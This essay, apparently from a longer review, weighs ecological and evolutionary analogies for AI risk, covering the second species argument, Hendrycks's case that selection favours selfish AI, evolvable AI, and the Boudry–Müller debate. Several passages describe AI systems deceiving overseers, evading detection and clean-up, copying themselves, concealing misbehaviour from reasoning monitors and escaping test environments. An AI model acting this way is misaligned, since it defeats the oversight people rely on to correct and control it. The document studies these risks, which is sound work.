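Northern animals may still have done much of the damage by eating the native animals. Faurby and Svenning (2016), in *The asymmetry in the Great American Biotic Interchange in mammals*, point out that South America had lacked effective mammalian predators, so its animals had not needed to evolve defences against them. If predation mattered, the southern animals that settled in the north should have been the ones that are hard to catch. Large animals and tree-dwellers did do best, as long as species that have since died out were counted. Northern animals going south showed no such pattern. The evidence is indirect, but it fits predation better than competition.

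*Historical biogeography of the Isthmus of Panama*, a review, keeps closer to the traditional story. It describes northern mammals as steadily replacing the natives of open country, which were "unused to effective predators". Even in this account, most of the birds, bats and smaller rainforest mammals survived.

Moravec's own example therefore gives little support to his general rule about superior competitors. It better supports a narrower claim, that long success against familiar dangers does not protect against an unfamiliar one. This could apply to technology. Banks and courts developed their defences against human swindlers, who get tired and can be in only one place at a time, and those defences may fail against a program that can pose as ten thousand customers at once. But this risk concerns exploitation, so it does not support the argument about prices, which has to be justified by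 economics.

A later invasion of South America matches Moravec's description much better. Humans arrived over 12,000 years ago and, according to the same review, killed most of the mammals weighing more than 44 kilograms.

### The second species argument

Many people who worry about AI use humans as the source case. Richard Ngo, in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), named this the "second species" argument, because humans might end up as only the second most powerful species on Earth. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* sets it out roughly like this:

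1. Humans dominate other animals, and have driven some of them extinct, mainly because humans have superior cognitive abilities.
2. So if another "species" comes along that surpasses us in these abilities, it will take control of the future away from us, and most of what could have made that future worthwhile will be lost.
3. AI will become that species.

It follows that advanced AI endangers humanity's future. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem. Again, the danger doesn't depend on hostility, since people who clear a forest to plant crops seldom wish the gorillas any harm.

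AI Impacts lists three objections, all to the first premise. The first is that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but don't dominate them in any obvious sense. The second is that "cognitive abilities" is a very broad term, and a calculator is better than anyone at arithmetic but has no power over people. The third is that humans may owe their position to culture, meaning the ability to communicate and to store what they learn, rather than to individual intelligence.

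The objection about culture seems the best of these. People with brains much like ours lived for a very long time as fairly scarce hunters and gatherers, and individual intelligence can't explain why that changed. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* gives a later version of the argument, which attributes human dominance to "cognitive and coordination abilities". This corrects the premise but offers little reassurance, because machines may be better placed than people to share what they learn. A person needs years to pass on a skill, and does it imperfectly, while a developer can copy everything one AI system has learned to a million others.

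The second premise has a more serious gap, because it moves from what a species can do to what it will do. Every animal descends from ancestors that survived and reproduced, so calling AI a species assumes, without argument, a drive to survive and spread, which an AI system need not have. Ngo addresses this gap in *AGI safety from first principles*, where greater intelligence leads to a loss of human control only if two further conditions hold. The AIs must be autonomous agents with long-term, large-scale goals, which Ngo expects because many training methods reinforce the pursuit of goals. Those goals must also conflict with what people want, which Ngo expects because human desires are complicated and the tools for shaping an AI's goals are inadequate.

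With these steps added, the argument relies little on the comparison with gorillas. The comparison still illustrates how a weaker party can lose its place without a fight. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whom AI Impacts quotes, likes it for that reason but calls it "very far from airtight logic".

### Natural selection among machines

Evolution might give AI systems the drive they otherwise lack. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that selection will act on AI systems whether or not anyone intends it to, and will tend to make them selfish.

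Natural selection needs three conditions, none of which requires genes or cells. Individuals must vary. Later individuals must resemble the ones they came from, which Hendrycks calls retention. Some variants must leave more copies than others because of how they differ. AI systems could easily meet all three conditions. Companies will adapt agents to different jobs and give them different rules, developers build new versions from old ones, and customers keep what works and drop the rest. The systems don't have to copy themselves, since people will copy them.

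Hendrycks expects competition among companies and armies to be the main force selecting AI systems. Suppose a company uses an AI to write its advertisements and has staff check each one. After a year without a mistake, the checking looks like a waste of money. The company then gives the system vaguer instructions and a budget, and later the power to hire and fire. A rival that keeps its human reviewers is slower and pays more, so it either does the same or loses business. An army that waits for human approval before firing faces the same pressure, with more at stake.

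Hendrycks argues that selfish traits spread because they give an agent more options. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" can do everything that one told "don't break the law" can, and can also break the law when nobody is looking. Over time it should do better on average, as should agents that deceive their overseers, gain influence or make themselves hard to switch off. "Selfish" here refers only to how an agent behaves towards others, not to feelings. If Hendrycks is right, it isn't enough for some developers to build considerate AIs, because less considerate ones will replace them.

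A small advantage is enough if there are many generations. Suppose, purely for illustration, that scrupulous agents increase by 5 percent per generation and unscrupulous ones by 10 percent, and that the unscrupulous ones start as 1 percent of the total. Their number relative to the others grows by a factor of 1.10/1.05 each time, so they reach half the population after

ln 99 / ln(1.10/1.05) ≈ 99 generations.

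A change that needs about 100 generations takes about 2,500 years in a species that breeds every 25 years, but less than two years in software with a new version every week. Hendrycks imagines far shorter generations, with AI systems modifying themselves hundreds or thousands of times an hour.

Evolution has also produced a good deal of cooperation, and Hendrycks considers whether the same mechanisms could protect people. Animals help relatives and others who can return the favour. But an AI would have much more in common with other AIs than with humans, and people may have little to offer in return once machines do everything better.

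The argument is weakest where it moves from calling AI agents ruthless to calling them selfish. An agent that breaks the law to raise its owner's profits does harm, but it still serves its owner. To count as an invader, it would have to spread whether or not its owner benefited. Owners generally prefer tools that obey them, and the philosopher Maarten Boudry argues on these grounds in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people are domesticating AI. Hendrycks's argument is stronger where owners can't see how an agent behaves, because an agent that hides its failures will sell as well as one that has none, and better than one that reports them.

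### Breeders and ecosystems

In *Evolvable AI* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, April 2026), the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels are more careful about who does the selecting. They define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. They think it may soon emerge from present trends, and they distinguish two ways it could go.

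In a "breeder" scenario, people decide what counts as success and control which systems reproduce, as farmers do with cattle. Programmers have worked like this since the 1960s. A recent example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which a language model rewrites the code of software agents and the program tests the new versions on programming tasks. The agents improve themselves, but Boudry points out that humans chose the tests.

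In an "ecosystem" scenario, nobody sets the criteria for selection, and whatever can spread does. The standard example is Tierra, a digital world that the ecologist Tom Ray built more than 30 years ago, in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes several developments that Ray had not designed. Parasites appeared that exploited their neighbours to avoid the work of copying. The neighbours evolved resistance, other programs began to exploit the parasites, and cheats invaded groups that had started to cooperate. Müller and colleagues conclude that selfish replication reliably leads to cheating and parasitism, even among very simple programs. Tierra is good evidence for that conclusion, but it is poor evidence that such programs could live outside an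 environment built for them, because Ray supplied everything they needed.

A breeder of programs could lose control of them, leaving them to evolve as organisms do in an ecosystem. Müller and colleagues argue that any imperfect control selects for the ability to evade it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. In a hypothetical case, 100 million copies of a program are loose, and 100 of them have a quirk that makes them harder to detect. Each clean-up deletes 99 percent of the ordinary copies but only half of the evasive ones, and the survivors then multiply back to the old total. This makes the evasive kind 50 times more common relative to ordinary copies each time, so after four rounds it makes up about six-sevenths of the total. If each clean-up had caught only 90 percent of the ordinary copies, the evasive kind would still be fewer than one in a thousand after four rounds.

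A better filter can make resistance evolve faster if evasive variants exist and some survive, but a filter that deletes every copy leaves nothing to evolve. Müller and colleagues therefore want humans to have complete control over the reproduction of AI systems, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works.

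They also doubt that breeding is as safe for AI as it has been for livestock. Farmers have selected for milk or wool, which don't help a cow or a sheep escape, but developers select for intelligence, which is largely how humans control other animals. Success would therefore reduce the developers' advantage over their systems. This is a reasonable worry, though intelligence doesn't by itself give a system any wish to escape.

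### Harm without intelligence

Evolvable AI could become dangerous long before it is more intelligent than people. The rabies virus has no mind, yet it changes the behaviour of mammals in ways that help it spread. Müller and colleagues also cite the Great Oxidation Event, in which microbes did damage without intending to. They therefore think that the point at which AI can evolve towards greater complexity may matter more than the point at which it matches human intelligence.

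The rabies example shows that manipulation doesn't require understanding. But the virus acquired its abilities over a very long history of infecting mammals, and a program would need a comparable number of trials on people, or some substitute for them. Rabies also hasn't displaced mammals, and it needs them, as most parasites need their hosts. To argue that AI could displace humans as well as harm them, Müller and colleagues return to something like Moravec's mechanism. AI systems and humans depend on some of the same resources, so they expect an efficient self-copier to divert what people need to survive "sooner or later". That follows only if nothing else stops its growth first, and something usually stops the growth of introduced species.

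AI might have a substitute for all those trials. Organisms mostly have to wait for random mutations, and what an animal learns in its lifetime is not written into its genes. An AI system could directly pass on what it had learned, and developers already merge parts of different models. AI could also borrow new abilities, as bacteria often do when they become resistant by taking up genes that unrelated bacteria have already evolved. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* explains how a language model might work out what function it needed to spread and then find code that provides it. This process would be closer to engineering than to natural selection, and potentially much faster than the evolution of either a virus or a rabbit.

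AI still lacks some traits of an invading species. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't maintain itself, because people build the chips and keep the power on. This dependence limits its ability to displace humans more than its ability to harm them. A program that spread through the world's data centres could do enormous damage while relying on human electricians, but it could not outlast them. Moravec's robots could, because they would run the mines and power stations themselves.

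Self-copying looks less distant. The April paper said that known agents could not fully replicate, but Müller and colleagues' *Reply to Boudry* (2026), published that July, cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or broke into other computers to do so. For copies to become an evolving population, they must also differ in ways that persist from one copy to the next and affect how well they spread. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) want regulators to test directly for self-copying combined with such differences, and to examine the whole system of tools and permissions around a model as well as the model itself.

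## The view that human direction makes technology different

Some writers think the comparison with ecological disruption fails because people can prevent and correct the harms of technology in ways that have no equivalent in a lake or on an island. Engineers can test a product before it spreads and release a corrected version afterwards, whereas Thomas Austin could do neither with his rabbits. Engineers foresee and remove some faults, buyers and regulators drive other faulty products off the market, and societies change their laws and habits in response to the remaining harm.

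Aviation is probably the best example in Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?* (2025). Flying has become much safer, even though airlines compete fiercely and careless ones might have been expected to win by charging less. Boudry and Friederich credit advances in engineering, national and international rules, and passengers who avoid airlines they don't trust. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements helped bankrupt the company. Nuclear power is now one of the safest sources of energy per unit produced, even counting the accidents, although early critics expected competition between suppliers to erode its safety standards. Competition selected among these products, as it does among animals, but people set the terms and many of them wanted safety.

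### Domesticated and feral AI

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich respond to Hendrycks's argument that competition will breed selfish AI. They accept that AI systems meet the three conditions for natural selection, but so do dogs in a breeder's kennel. Selection in the wild tends to produce selfish animals because, in almost every environment, animals that protect themselves and grab resources leave more offspring. A breeder may kill a dog that bites people, or at least won't breed from it, so many breeds have become meek. Hendrycks's premises establish only that some kind of selection will act on AI, but his conclusion requires blind selection, in which nobody chooses what reproduces.

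Boudry and Friederich use an idea from the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith to describe how far apart the two kinds are. In 2009 he proposed placing evolving populations in a "Darwinian space", in which each dimension is a matter of degree. One dimension is how accurately offspring copy their parents. Another is how much success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck, and a third is whether small changes in design make small differences to success. A population can be a textbook case of natural selection on some dimensions and a doubtful one on others. Most computer viruses are doubtful cases because they copy themselves but don't vary.

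AI development differs greatly from textbook biological evolution. Companies borrow one another's improvements, so features spread between unrelated systems and there is no clean family tree. New versions often come from large redesigns, whereas evolution works mostly through small mutations. Designers can also partly predict what a change will do, and they choose which versions to keep. Only designers' foresight and control give much reassurance, since bacteria also pass genes between separate lineages.

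Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it has escaped that control. Most house cats choose their own mates, so by this standard people have only half domesticated them. People have domesticated AI systems more thoroughly. OpenAI's staff produced GPT-5 by deciding what to build, keep and release, rather than by leaving GPT-4 to compete in the wild and make slightly different copies of itself.

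Boudry and Friederich add that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill. The two authors argue only that AI won't become selfish by accident while people are doing the selecting. They set aside another route to the same danger, instrumental convergence, in which a sufficiently intelligent system might protect itself and seek power because doing so helps with almost any goal. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry dismisses this idea as resting on contested assumptions about how thinking relates to motivation, but people who find it convincing will get little reassurance from the comparison with dogs.

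Boudry and Friederich's main concession to Hendrycks is about feral AI. If AI systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing time and money over many generations, the two philosophers would expect them to seek dominance and resist being switched off. This could start by accident or on purpose. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos has imagined an army breeding the perfect soldier by letting millions of robots fight in a walled jungle for control of the factory that makes them.

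Boudry and Friederich also think that a highly intelligent AI might escape human control without becoming subject to blind evolution, because it could plan its own improvements. They count this as a further reason to expect natural selection to matter less in future. This is an odd reason for reassurance, because machines that breed themselves for their own purposes would also be outside human direction.

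### The exchange with the evolutionary biologists

Müller and colleagues criticized this argument in their April 2026 article on evolvable AI. Boudry answered in an essay and a shorter letter, and each side has since replied once more. Both sides think blind evolution among AI systems would be dangerous. They disagree about how close it is and how badly breeding could go wrong in the meantime.

Müller and colleagues worry that breeding for intelligence, unlike breeding for milk, erodes the breeder's control. Boudry answers that people have been selecting chess programs for intelligence for decades, and that the programs now play far better than any grandmaster but are no harder to control. He thinks a desire to dominate has to come from a programmer or from thousands of generations of blind selection. The chess programs support the claim that skill doesn't create motives, but they are weak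 evidence about control, because a program that can only make legal chess moves could not escape however clever it became.

Müller and colleagues have a better argument in their reply. Developers increasingly judge an AI system by its outward behaviour, as breeders judge a dog, because they can't predict from its internal structure what it will do. Tests of behaviour can easily miss a rare catastrophic failure. If a system fails disastrously once in 100,000 tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks has about a 90 percent chance of finding no such failure (0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). Customers who gave the system 100 million tasks would encounter about 1,000 disasters.

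Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, grants that this is probably true and risky, but points out that all breeders worked this way until recently. Dog breeders, for example, selected animals for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. But a breeder who misjudges a puppy has one bad dog, while a developer may release a misjudged system to millions of people at once. Breeding without knowing genetics has also gone wrong. Boudry and Friederich themselves mention potato varieties that turned poisonous when a dormant gene reactivated.

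Writers also disagree about who the breeder is. Anyone can download and alter an open-weights model, one whose developer has published the trained network. In a passage that Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues write that with so many users, hobbyists and competitors doing the selecting, the process "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Even if the original company selects for docility, a social media platform may later select for what holds people's attention, and criminals for what gets past the filters.

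Boudry replies that domestication has usually happened without a central plan. Thousands of medieval farmers and dog owners bred animals for their own purposes. He thinks varied aims should even make AI systems less likely to all converge on one selfish type, just as they produced many kinds of dog. An AI bred to hold attention is like a cigarette designed to be addictive. It does harm, but the harm comes from a person who wanted the profit.

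Boudry is right that having many breeders is not the same as blind selection. But their variety protects people only if they want different traits, and many of them would find the ability to hold attention or evade filters useful. A dog breeder can also end a line by no longer breeding from it, while nobody can recall a model that thousands of strangers have downloaded. Boudry and Friederich's own test of domestication is control of reproduction, and it is hard to name anyone who controls the reproduction of such a model. This may be Müller and colleagues' best point, but they did not return to it in their reply.

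They also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues say that AI systems already deceive people, which makes it hard to select the safe ones. Boudry thinks that most of this is a kind of role-play. Language models learn from text by people, and people lie, so a model in a story about a rogue AI will write what a rogue AI would write, just as it will declare love in a romance. In biology, deception helps the deceiver survive or reproduce. A moth with misleading markings has no intentions, but its genes spread if the markings fool birds. A model gains nothing comparable from fooling a customer. If anything, it loses, because developers retrain models they catch deceiving. Boudry and Friederich had already argued that deception can't explain where a system's selfishness came from, because the system needs some selfishness before it has a reason to hide it.

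Müller and colleagues reply that deception gives a system leverage over people however the deception arose, and that the system might then gain further abilities, including copying itself with variations. Boudry's distinction is the right one for deciding whether AI systems are already evolving to be selfish, but it matters much less to whether breeders can trust their tests, because a false answer misleads the tester whether or not the system has anything to gain.

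Boudry thinks some AI systems will probably go feral eventually. Although he rejects Müller and colleagues' appeal to the precautionary principle, he supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents. He doubts that an escape would end the world, because defenders have kept computer viruses in check for decades and parasites rarely exterminate their hosts. But parasites do sometimes exterminate hosts that are new to them. A fungus that people have carried around the world has probably wiped out dozens of frog species. Boudry himself recognizes one exception, the large mammals that humans hunted to extinction, but argues that feral AI would have to compete with well-behaved AI on our side. That would help only if the well-behaved systems were about as capable as the feral ones and people could tell them apart.

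### Does mutual dependence protect people?

Even without a breeder, a species may suffer if it destroys another that it depends on. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, argues that fear of extinction by AI rests on a mistaken picture of evolution as a battle for dominance. Species depend on one another, and natural selection is very likely to produce mutualism, a relationship in which both parties gain. Most extinctions result from changes in the environment, and even when one species destroys another, superior intelligence isn't the main factor. In the Late Devonian, more than 350 million years ago, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and may have helped to kill three quarters of all species, including many that were probably more intelligent than plants.

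Richards and colleagues recognize three ways in which one species can wipe out another: competing with it for resources, hunting it, and altering its climate or habitat. They argue that none of these applies to AI today. People supply its energy and chips, so it isn't competing with them for either. It can't hunt anyone unless governments give it weapons, and people decide how many data centres to build. A superintelligent AI would presumably understand that it needed humans as much as humans need the plants that make oxygen. To do without people, it would need automated mines, ships, power stations and chip factories, and people could intervene at every step towards building them.

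The essay is right that competition seldom explains an extinction, and the fossil record of South America's sabre-tooths supports this. But most competing animals have fairly similar abilities. Humans are the main exception, and they have caused a great many extinctions. The Devonian plants are an awkward example for an essay meant to reassure, because they did their damage without intelligence or hostility. People understand that they need plants, but they have still cleared about a third of the world's forests.

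A critic can accept that technology currently depends on people and still expect this to end, because companies and armies would gain by handing more of the supply chain to machines. The checkpoints help only if people are willing to stop at them. They might not be, as in Hendrycks's example of a company that gives up its human reviewers because a rival has done so.

### How accurately would people have to reward good behaviour?

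The novelist Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 that machines would treat people kindly because the machines' existence would depend on ours. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, built a mathematical model to find out when this would be true. In the model, dependence alone is not enough. If helpful AI systems make humanity richer, and richer people then build more AI of every kind, unhelpful systems share the benefit without having contributed to it. Helpfulness spreads only if people favour the helpful systems in particular.

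Each AI lineage in the model is a large family of copies that share the same software. For example, OpenAI reported running about 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematical problem in September 2026. An aligned copy uses a fraction c of its resources to help people, and a self-directed copy uses everything to make more copies. In each generation, a shock such as a failure in the shared software hits the whole family with probability p, and the copies then need repair. People repair an aligned copy with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s. If s is 1, they can tell the two apart perfectly, and if it is ½, they are guessing. The family may also be able to repair itself, and a measures that ability relative to human repair.

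Growth compounds, so one near-total loss can wipe out the gains of many good generations. The family that grows fastest in the long run therefore keeps some aligned behaviour as insurance. Natural selection favours an aligned share of

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + a)/(2s − 1),

or zero if the result is negative, and one if it is greater than one. The first term is the value of the insurance. The second is larger when people repair self-directed copies by mistake and when the family can manage its own repairs. The table applies the formula to values that Lo and Zhao use as an illustration, with a shock in 2 percent of generations and alignment costing a tenth of a copy's resources.

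| Accuracy of human repair (s) | Aligned share if AI cannot repair itself | Aligned share if AI repairs itself a tenth as well as people do |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 20 percent | 10 percent |
| 95 percent | 15 percent | 4 percent |
| 90 percent | 8 percent | 0 |
| 85 percent | 0 | 0 |

With these values, people must be right more than about 85.5 percent of the time to get any alignment. Once the AI family can repair itself about a fifth as well as people can, even perfect accuracy produces no alignment.

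The prospects for alignment are much better if people also reward aligned copies in ordinary times, as paying customers do. If B is the reward as a fraction of what a copy normally earns, complete alignment wins whenever (2s − 1)B ≥ c. At 90 percent accuracy, a reward of 12.5 percent would cover the cost in the table. This supports Boudry's belief that ordinary commerce can keep AI domesticated, provided that customers can recognize what they are paying for.

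Lo and Zhao also show how this arrangement could decay. Checking AI systems takes effort, and if everyone enjoys the benefits of well-behaved AI, those who skip the checking do better than those who don't. AI families may do better by investing in their own repairs than by earning human help. Alignment may also persist at a level too low for people to survive. In one set of simulations, human survival required an aligned share of 32 percent. Across 1,000 random sequences of shocks from the same starting point, the aligned share passed that level within ten human generations in only 52 percent. In the failed run they describe in detail, the AI population suffered fewer early shocks and grew so fast that its harmful effects arrived before its incentives had improved.

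These percentages don't estimate the real odds, because the model's parameters are invented. The model also assumes that self-directed AI harms people and that the harm increases as the ratio of AI systems to humans rises, which is much of what sceptics dispute. Its more useful result is that harsher control can't make up for a breeder's poor judgement. If people severely restrict the copying of every system that looks self-directed, selection may favour systems that only look aligned. Lo and Zhao cite an experiment in which researchers penalized AI models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning, and the models learned to conceal it.

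They also cite an incident in 2026 in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into another company's systems. The incident shows that AI can escape from where people put it even while people fully control its reproduction. But the agents had not gone feral in Boudry and Friederich's sense, because they had not descended from generations of copies competing in the wild.

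### AI as normal technology

Breeding is only part of the case for human direction. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put more weight on how slowly societies adopt technology. They count electricity as a normal technology, so "normal" doesn't mean trivial. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption, which tends to be the slowest of the three. Factory owners who replaced steam engines with electric motors gained little at first. The large gains came decades later, after they had rebuilt their factories to take advantage of motors that could go anywhere on the floor.

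Slow adoption gives people time to discover mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor also don't think that controlling AI requires getting its goals exactly right, because people can audit it, monitor it and limit what it can access. They expect this supervision to become a large part of human work. If they are right, the rabbits, which entered fields without anyone's consent, are a poor model for most AI. A hospital, for example, starts using a diagnostic system only after buying it, training its staff and getting legal approval.

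Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will become an uncontrollable superintelligence. They mainly recommend that governments make society more resilient. Someone who accepted the comparison with a lake would recommend much the same.

The argument can survive fast technical progress because it is mainly about adoption. But slow adoption protects people only from harms that depend on adoption. A hospital's caution about using AI does not slow down a criminal who uses AI to break into its computers, or an agent that has already left its test environment. Competition can also weaken that caution, as it did for Hendrycks's company. The view is therefore more convincing about AI's effects on medicine or law than about the feral systems that worry Müller and colleagues.

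### A bet on human inventiveness

The biologist Paul Ehrlich's prediction of mass famine was a partial test of whether ecological reasoning works for an inventive species. Ehrlich, who studied butterflies, warned in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. An animal population that outgrows its food supply crashes, and Ehrlich thought humanity was about to do the same. The economist Julian Simon believed that people respond to shortages in a way that butterflies can't. A shortage raises prices, which gives people a reason to find more of the material, use less of it or invent a substitute.

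In 1980 Simon offered to bet that raw materials would become cheaper. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose five metals (copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten) and imagined buying $200 worth of each. If the same quantities cost more than $1,000 in September 1990, after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay them the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich's group would pay him. The world's population grew by more than 800 million during the decade, yet all five metals became cheaper in real terms. Their total price had fallen by about 58 percent after inflation, so Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

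Simon was right about the decade, but he was also lucky. Metals were expensive in 1980, and a recession soon reduced demand for them. The price of tin collapsed in 1985, when an international cartel ran out of money to support it. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or Skill?*, imagined the same bet over other ten-year periods since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won more often than not, so a single decade's result could not settle the argument. Their finding doesn't prove that metals were becoming steadily scarcer, since prices can rise in most decades and still fall over a century if the falls are larger than the rises.

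The famines are better evidence for Simon's side. Some terrible ones occurred in the 1970s, but they were far smaller than Ehrlich had predicted, largely because plant breeders and farmers had greatly increased wheat and rice yields. An ecologist who treated the food supply as fixed would have missed that increase, just as someone who treats AI's dangers as fixed will miss whatever people do about them.

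Human inventiveness works best, however, when someone gains by solving the problem. A copper shortage raises the price of copper, so whoever relieves it makes money. Similarly, a company whose AI keeps making mistakes loses customers, so it has good reason to fix them. But customers don't pay more today when AI systems become slightly more likely to escape control.

Ehrlich later looked for a bet on problems of this second kind. In 1995 he and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider challenged Simon to bet on 15 trends, including global temperature and the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. Simon declined, saying he would bet only on direct measures of human welfare, such as life expectancy. Life expectancy has risen since then, but so has carbon dioxide, because most people who emit it pay little or nothing to do so.

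## The view that technology and ecological disruption are one process

Some scientists think it is a mistake to compare technology with ecological disruption as if they were separate things, because technology now causes most of the disruption. The fertilizer that clouds a lake comes from factories, a ship carried the rabbits to Melbourne, and farms, mines and engines put pressure on the planetary boundaries. Of the ecological cases that writers usually cite, only the Great Oxidation Event happened without people.

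The best evidence for the view is the size of what people have built. *Delineating the technosphere* (Galbraith, Al Faisal and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the world's buildings, roads, machines and other artifacts weigh about a trillion tonnes, roughly as much as the dry mass of all living things. Vehicles, ships and machinery make up less than 2 percent of this, but they weigh about as much as all the animals on Earth. Machines also seem to move about ten times as much rock and soil each year as all natural processes combined.

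If technology is causing the disruption, no analogy is needed to link the two. Scientists can directly measure what fertilizer does to lakes, for example. But this kind of evidence covers only harms that pass through the living world, so it doesn't extend to a market crash or an AI system that deceives its owner. To include such cases, one has to make the bolder claim that technology as a whole is a natural system, much as the living world is.

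### Haff's technosphere

Peter Haff, a physicist turned geologist at Duke University, makes that claim. *Technosphere* (Haff, 2023) defines the technosphere as the interlinked network of the world's humans and their artifacts. It includes computers, armies, crops, farm soil, artworks, political parties and most people. In a conversation with Hörl, Haff says it is basically civilization, down to the bottles of water on the table. He considers it a new sphere of the Earth, alongside air, water, rock and life, and thinks people are parts of it rather than its designers.

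Haff calls the technosphere "effectively autonomous", meaning largely beyond human control. He doesn't think it is conscious. He relies on the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, who showed that a controller needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it faces. In the simplest case, if there are D kinds of disturbance and R possible responses, even a perfect controller can't reduce the number of different outcomes below D/R. A controller with 50 responses to 1,000 kinds of disturbance would be left with at least 20 outcomes, so it couldn't guarantee a particular one. The technosphere has billions of people and trillions of artifacts, so Haff concludes that it can behave in more ways than anyone knows about or could regulate.

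Haff also proposes that any such system tends to keep itself going, that its parts must help with this, and that it rewards or compels them to do so. For example, commuters drive to work because the job pays for their food and the town has no trains, and their fuel and taxes pay for more roads, though nobody has to intend this. One of six rules in Haff (2014), *Humans and technology in the Anthropocene*, is that most people can't significantly influence large technological systems. A commuter who sells the car in protest loses the job without getting rid of the motorway.

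### Does this hide human choices?

Donges, Lucht and colleagues (2017), in *The technosphere in Earth system analysis*, call this an extreme position. If technology followed its own course, any plan to make it less harmful would be futile. They point out that governments have banned CFCs, the gases that were destroying the ozone layer, and that Germany decided to give up nuclear power. An individual may be unable to change a power grid, but individuals form governments and other large organizations, which can. People also study their situation and act on what they learn, and Donges and colleagues think Haff's biggest mistake is to treat this as having no effect on the whole system.

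Haff replied in 2023 that a detached, physical view shows which humane goals are achievable. In *The Anthropocene Illusion*, he argues that his critics wrongly assume only humans have agency and so mistake the technosphere for a purely human creation.

The two counterexamples are weaker than they look, because in both cases people replaced one technology with another. Refrigerators went on working with different gases, and Germans went on using electricity after their last reactors closed in 2023. Haff could accept both and still say that nobody can stop the system as a whole from growing. But the CFC ban exposes a gap in the argument from Ashby. Governments needed to control only one outcome, not respond to everything people might do with a refrigerator, and relatively few companies made the gases. So people can control the part that matters without controlling civilization in general.

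Haff's advice also assumes more choice than his theory seems to allow. He thinks that human well-being requires ever more energy, but that this growth can't continue indefinitely because its side effects would eventually outrun people's ability to respond. For the short run he suggests, as a compromise, that people support the growth but steer the energy into fields such as medicine and removing carbon from the air. People could do this only if they had a good deal of control over the technosphere.

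Galbraith and colleagues keep the word "technosphere" but leave people out of it, partly to meet the objection from Donges and colleagues. They also leave out soil. This matters a great deal to the total, since estimates that include disturbed soil and sediment run to around 30 trillion tonnes. Their technosphere feeds its own growth, because trucks and cement works help to build more trucks and cement works. If T is its mass, then

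dT/dt = cT,

and since 1900 c has averaged about 3.6 percent a year, which doubles the mass roughly every 20 years. Termite mounds don't grow like this, because a mound does not help to build other mounds except by keeping termites alive.

Galbraith and colleagues say that self-feeding growth, though it looks like support for Haff, does not imply that technology is autonomous, because c depends on what societies do. For most of history, c was far lower. If the mass had always grown at 3 percent a year, everything people had built by about 1330 would have weighed one tonne, but the Great Pyramid alone weighs about 6 million tonnes. Fossil fuels and new forms of social organization probably raised c, and other changes could lower it.

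Calling the technosphere "autonomous" can also do harm if people believe it. technosphere.blog's *Why we can regain agency and how* (2019) argues that scientists who describe the technosphere as unstoppable may add to the helplessness they describe. Haff's rule is that *most* people can't influence large systems, which leaves important exceptions. The head of an oil company and a villager without electricity are both parts of the technosphere, but only the executive can cancel a pipeline. For the same reason, the theory is a poor guide to AI, where a few companies decide when to train and release the most capable models.

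### Anthropocene traps

In *Evolution of the polycrisis* (2024), Jørgensen, Jansen and colleagues, a research group in Stockholm, try to explain how people can make real choices and still produce outcomes nobody wanted. They start from the evolutionary trap, in which behaviour that once helped an animal now harms it because its surroundings have changed. Seabirds, for example, eat floating plastic because it resembles their food. The group looks for similar traps that affect humanity as a whole in the Anthropocene, the period in which people have become a major influence on the Earth.

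Antibiotic resistance shows how technology and evolution can form a single process. Doctors use a drug because it works, bacteria evolve resistance to it, chemists develop another drug, and the cycle repeats. Everyone involved may be acting sensibly, but medicine comes to depend on a continuing supply of new drugs and can't easily end that dependence.

The researchers found 14 such traps, five of which concern technology. They think a trap develops in four phases: a new practice starts, it spreads around the world, its early harms go unnoticed, and something makes it very hard to give up.

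| Technology trap | Case the researchers assessed | What makes it hard to escape | Phase | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure lock-in | Fossil-fuel infrastructure | Constraints such as money already spent | Unnoticed harm or trapped | Mixed |
| Chemical pollution | Chemicals without safety assessments | Permanence, tipping points | Trapped | Mixed |
| Existential technology | Nuclear weapons | Permanence | Trapped | Mixed |
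| Technological autonomy | AI and robotics | Permanence | Spreading or unnoticed harm | Growing |
| Misinformation | "Post-truth" politics | Permanence, conflict | Unnoticed harm or trapped | Growing |

"Permanence" means that a technology, once invented, is unlikely to disappear entirely. This is true of the knowledge of how to make it, but a technology that survives only in textbooks does little damage. The researchers themselves rate the trend for nuclear weapons as mixed, partly because there are fewer warheads than in the past.

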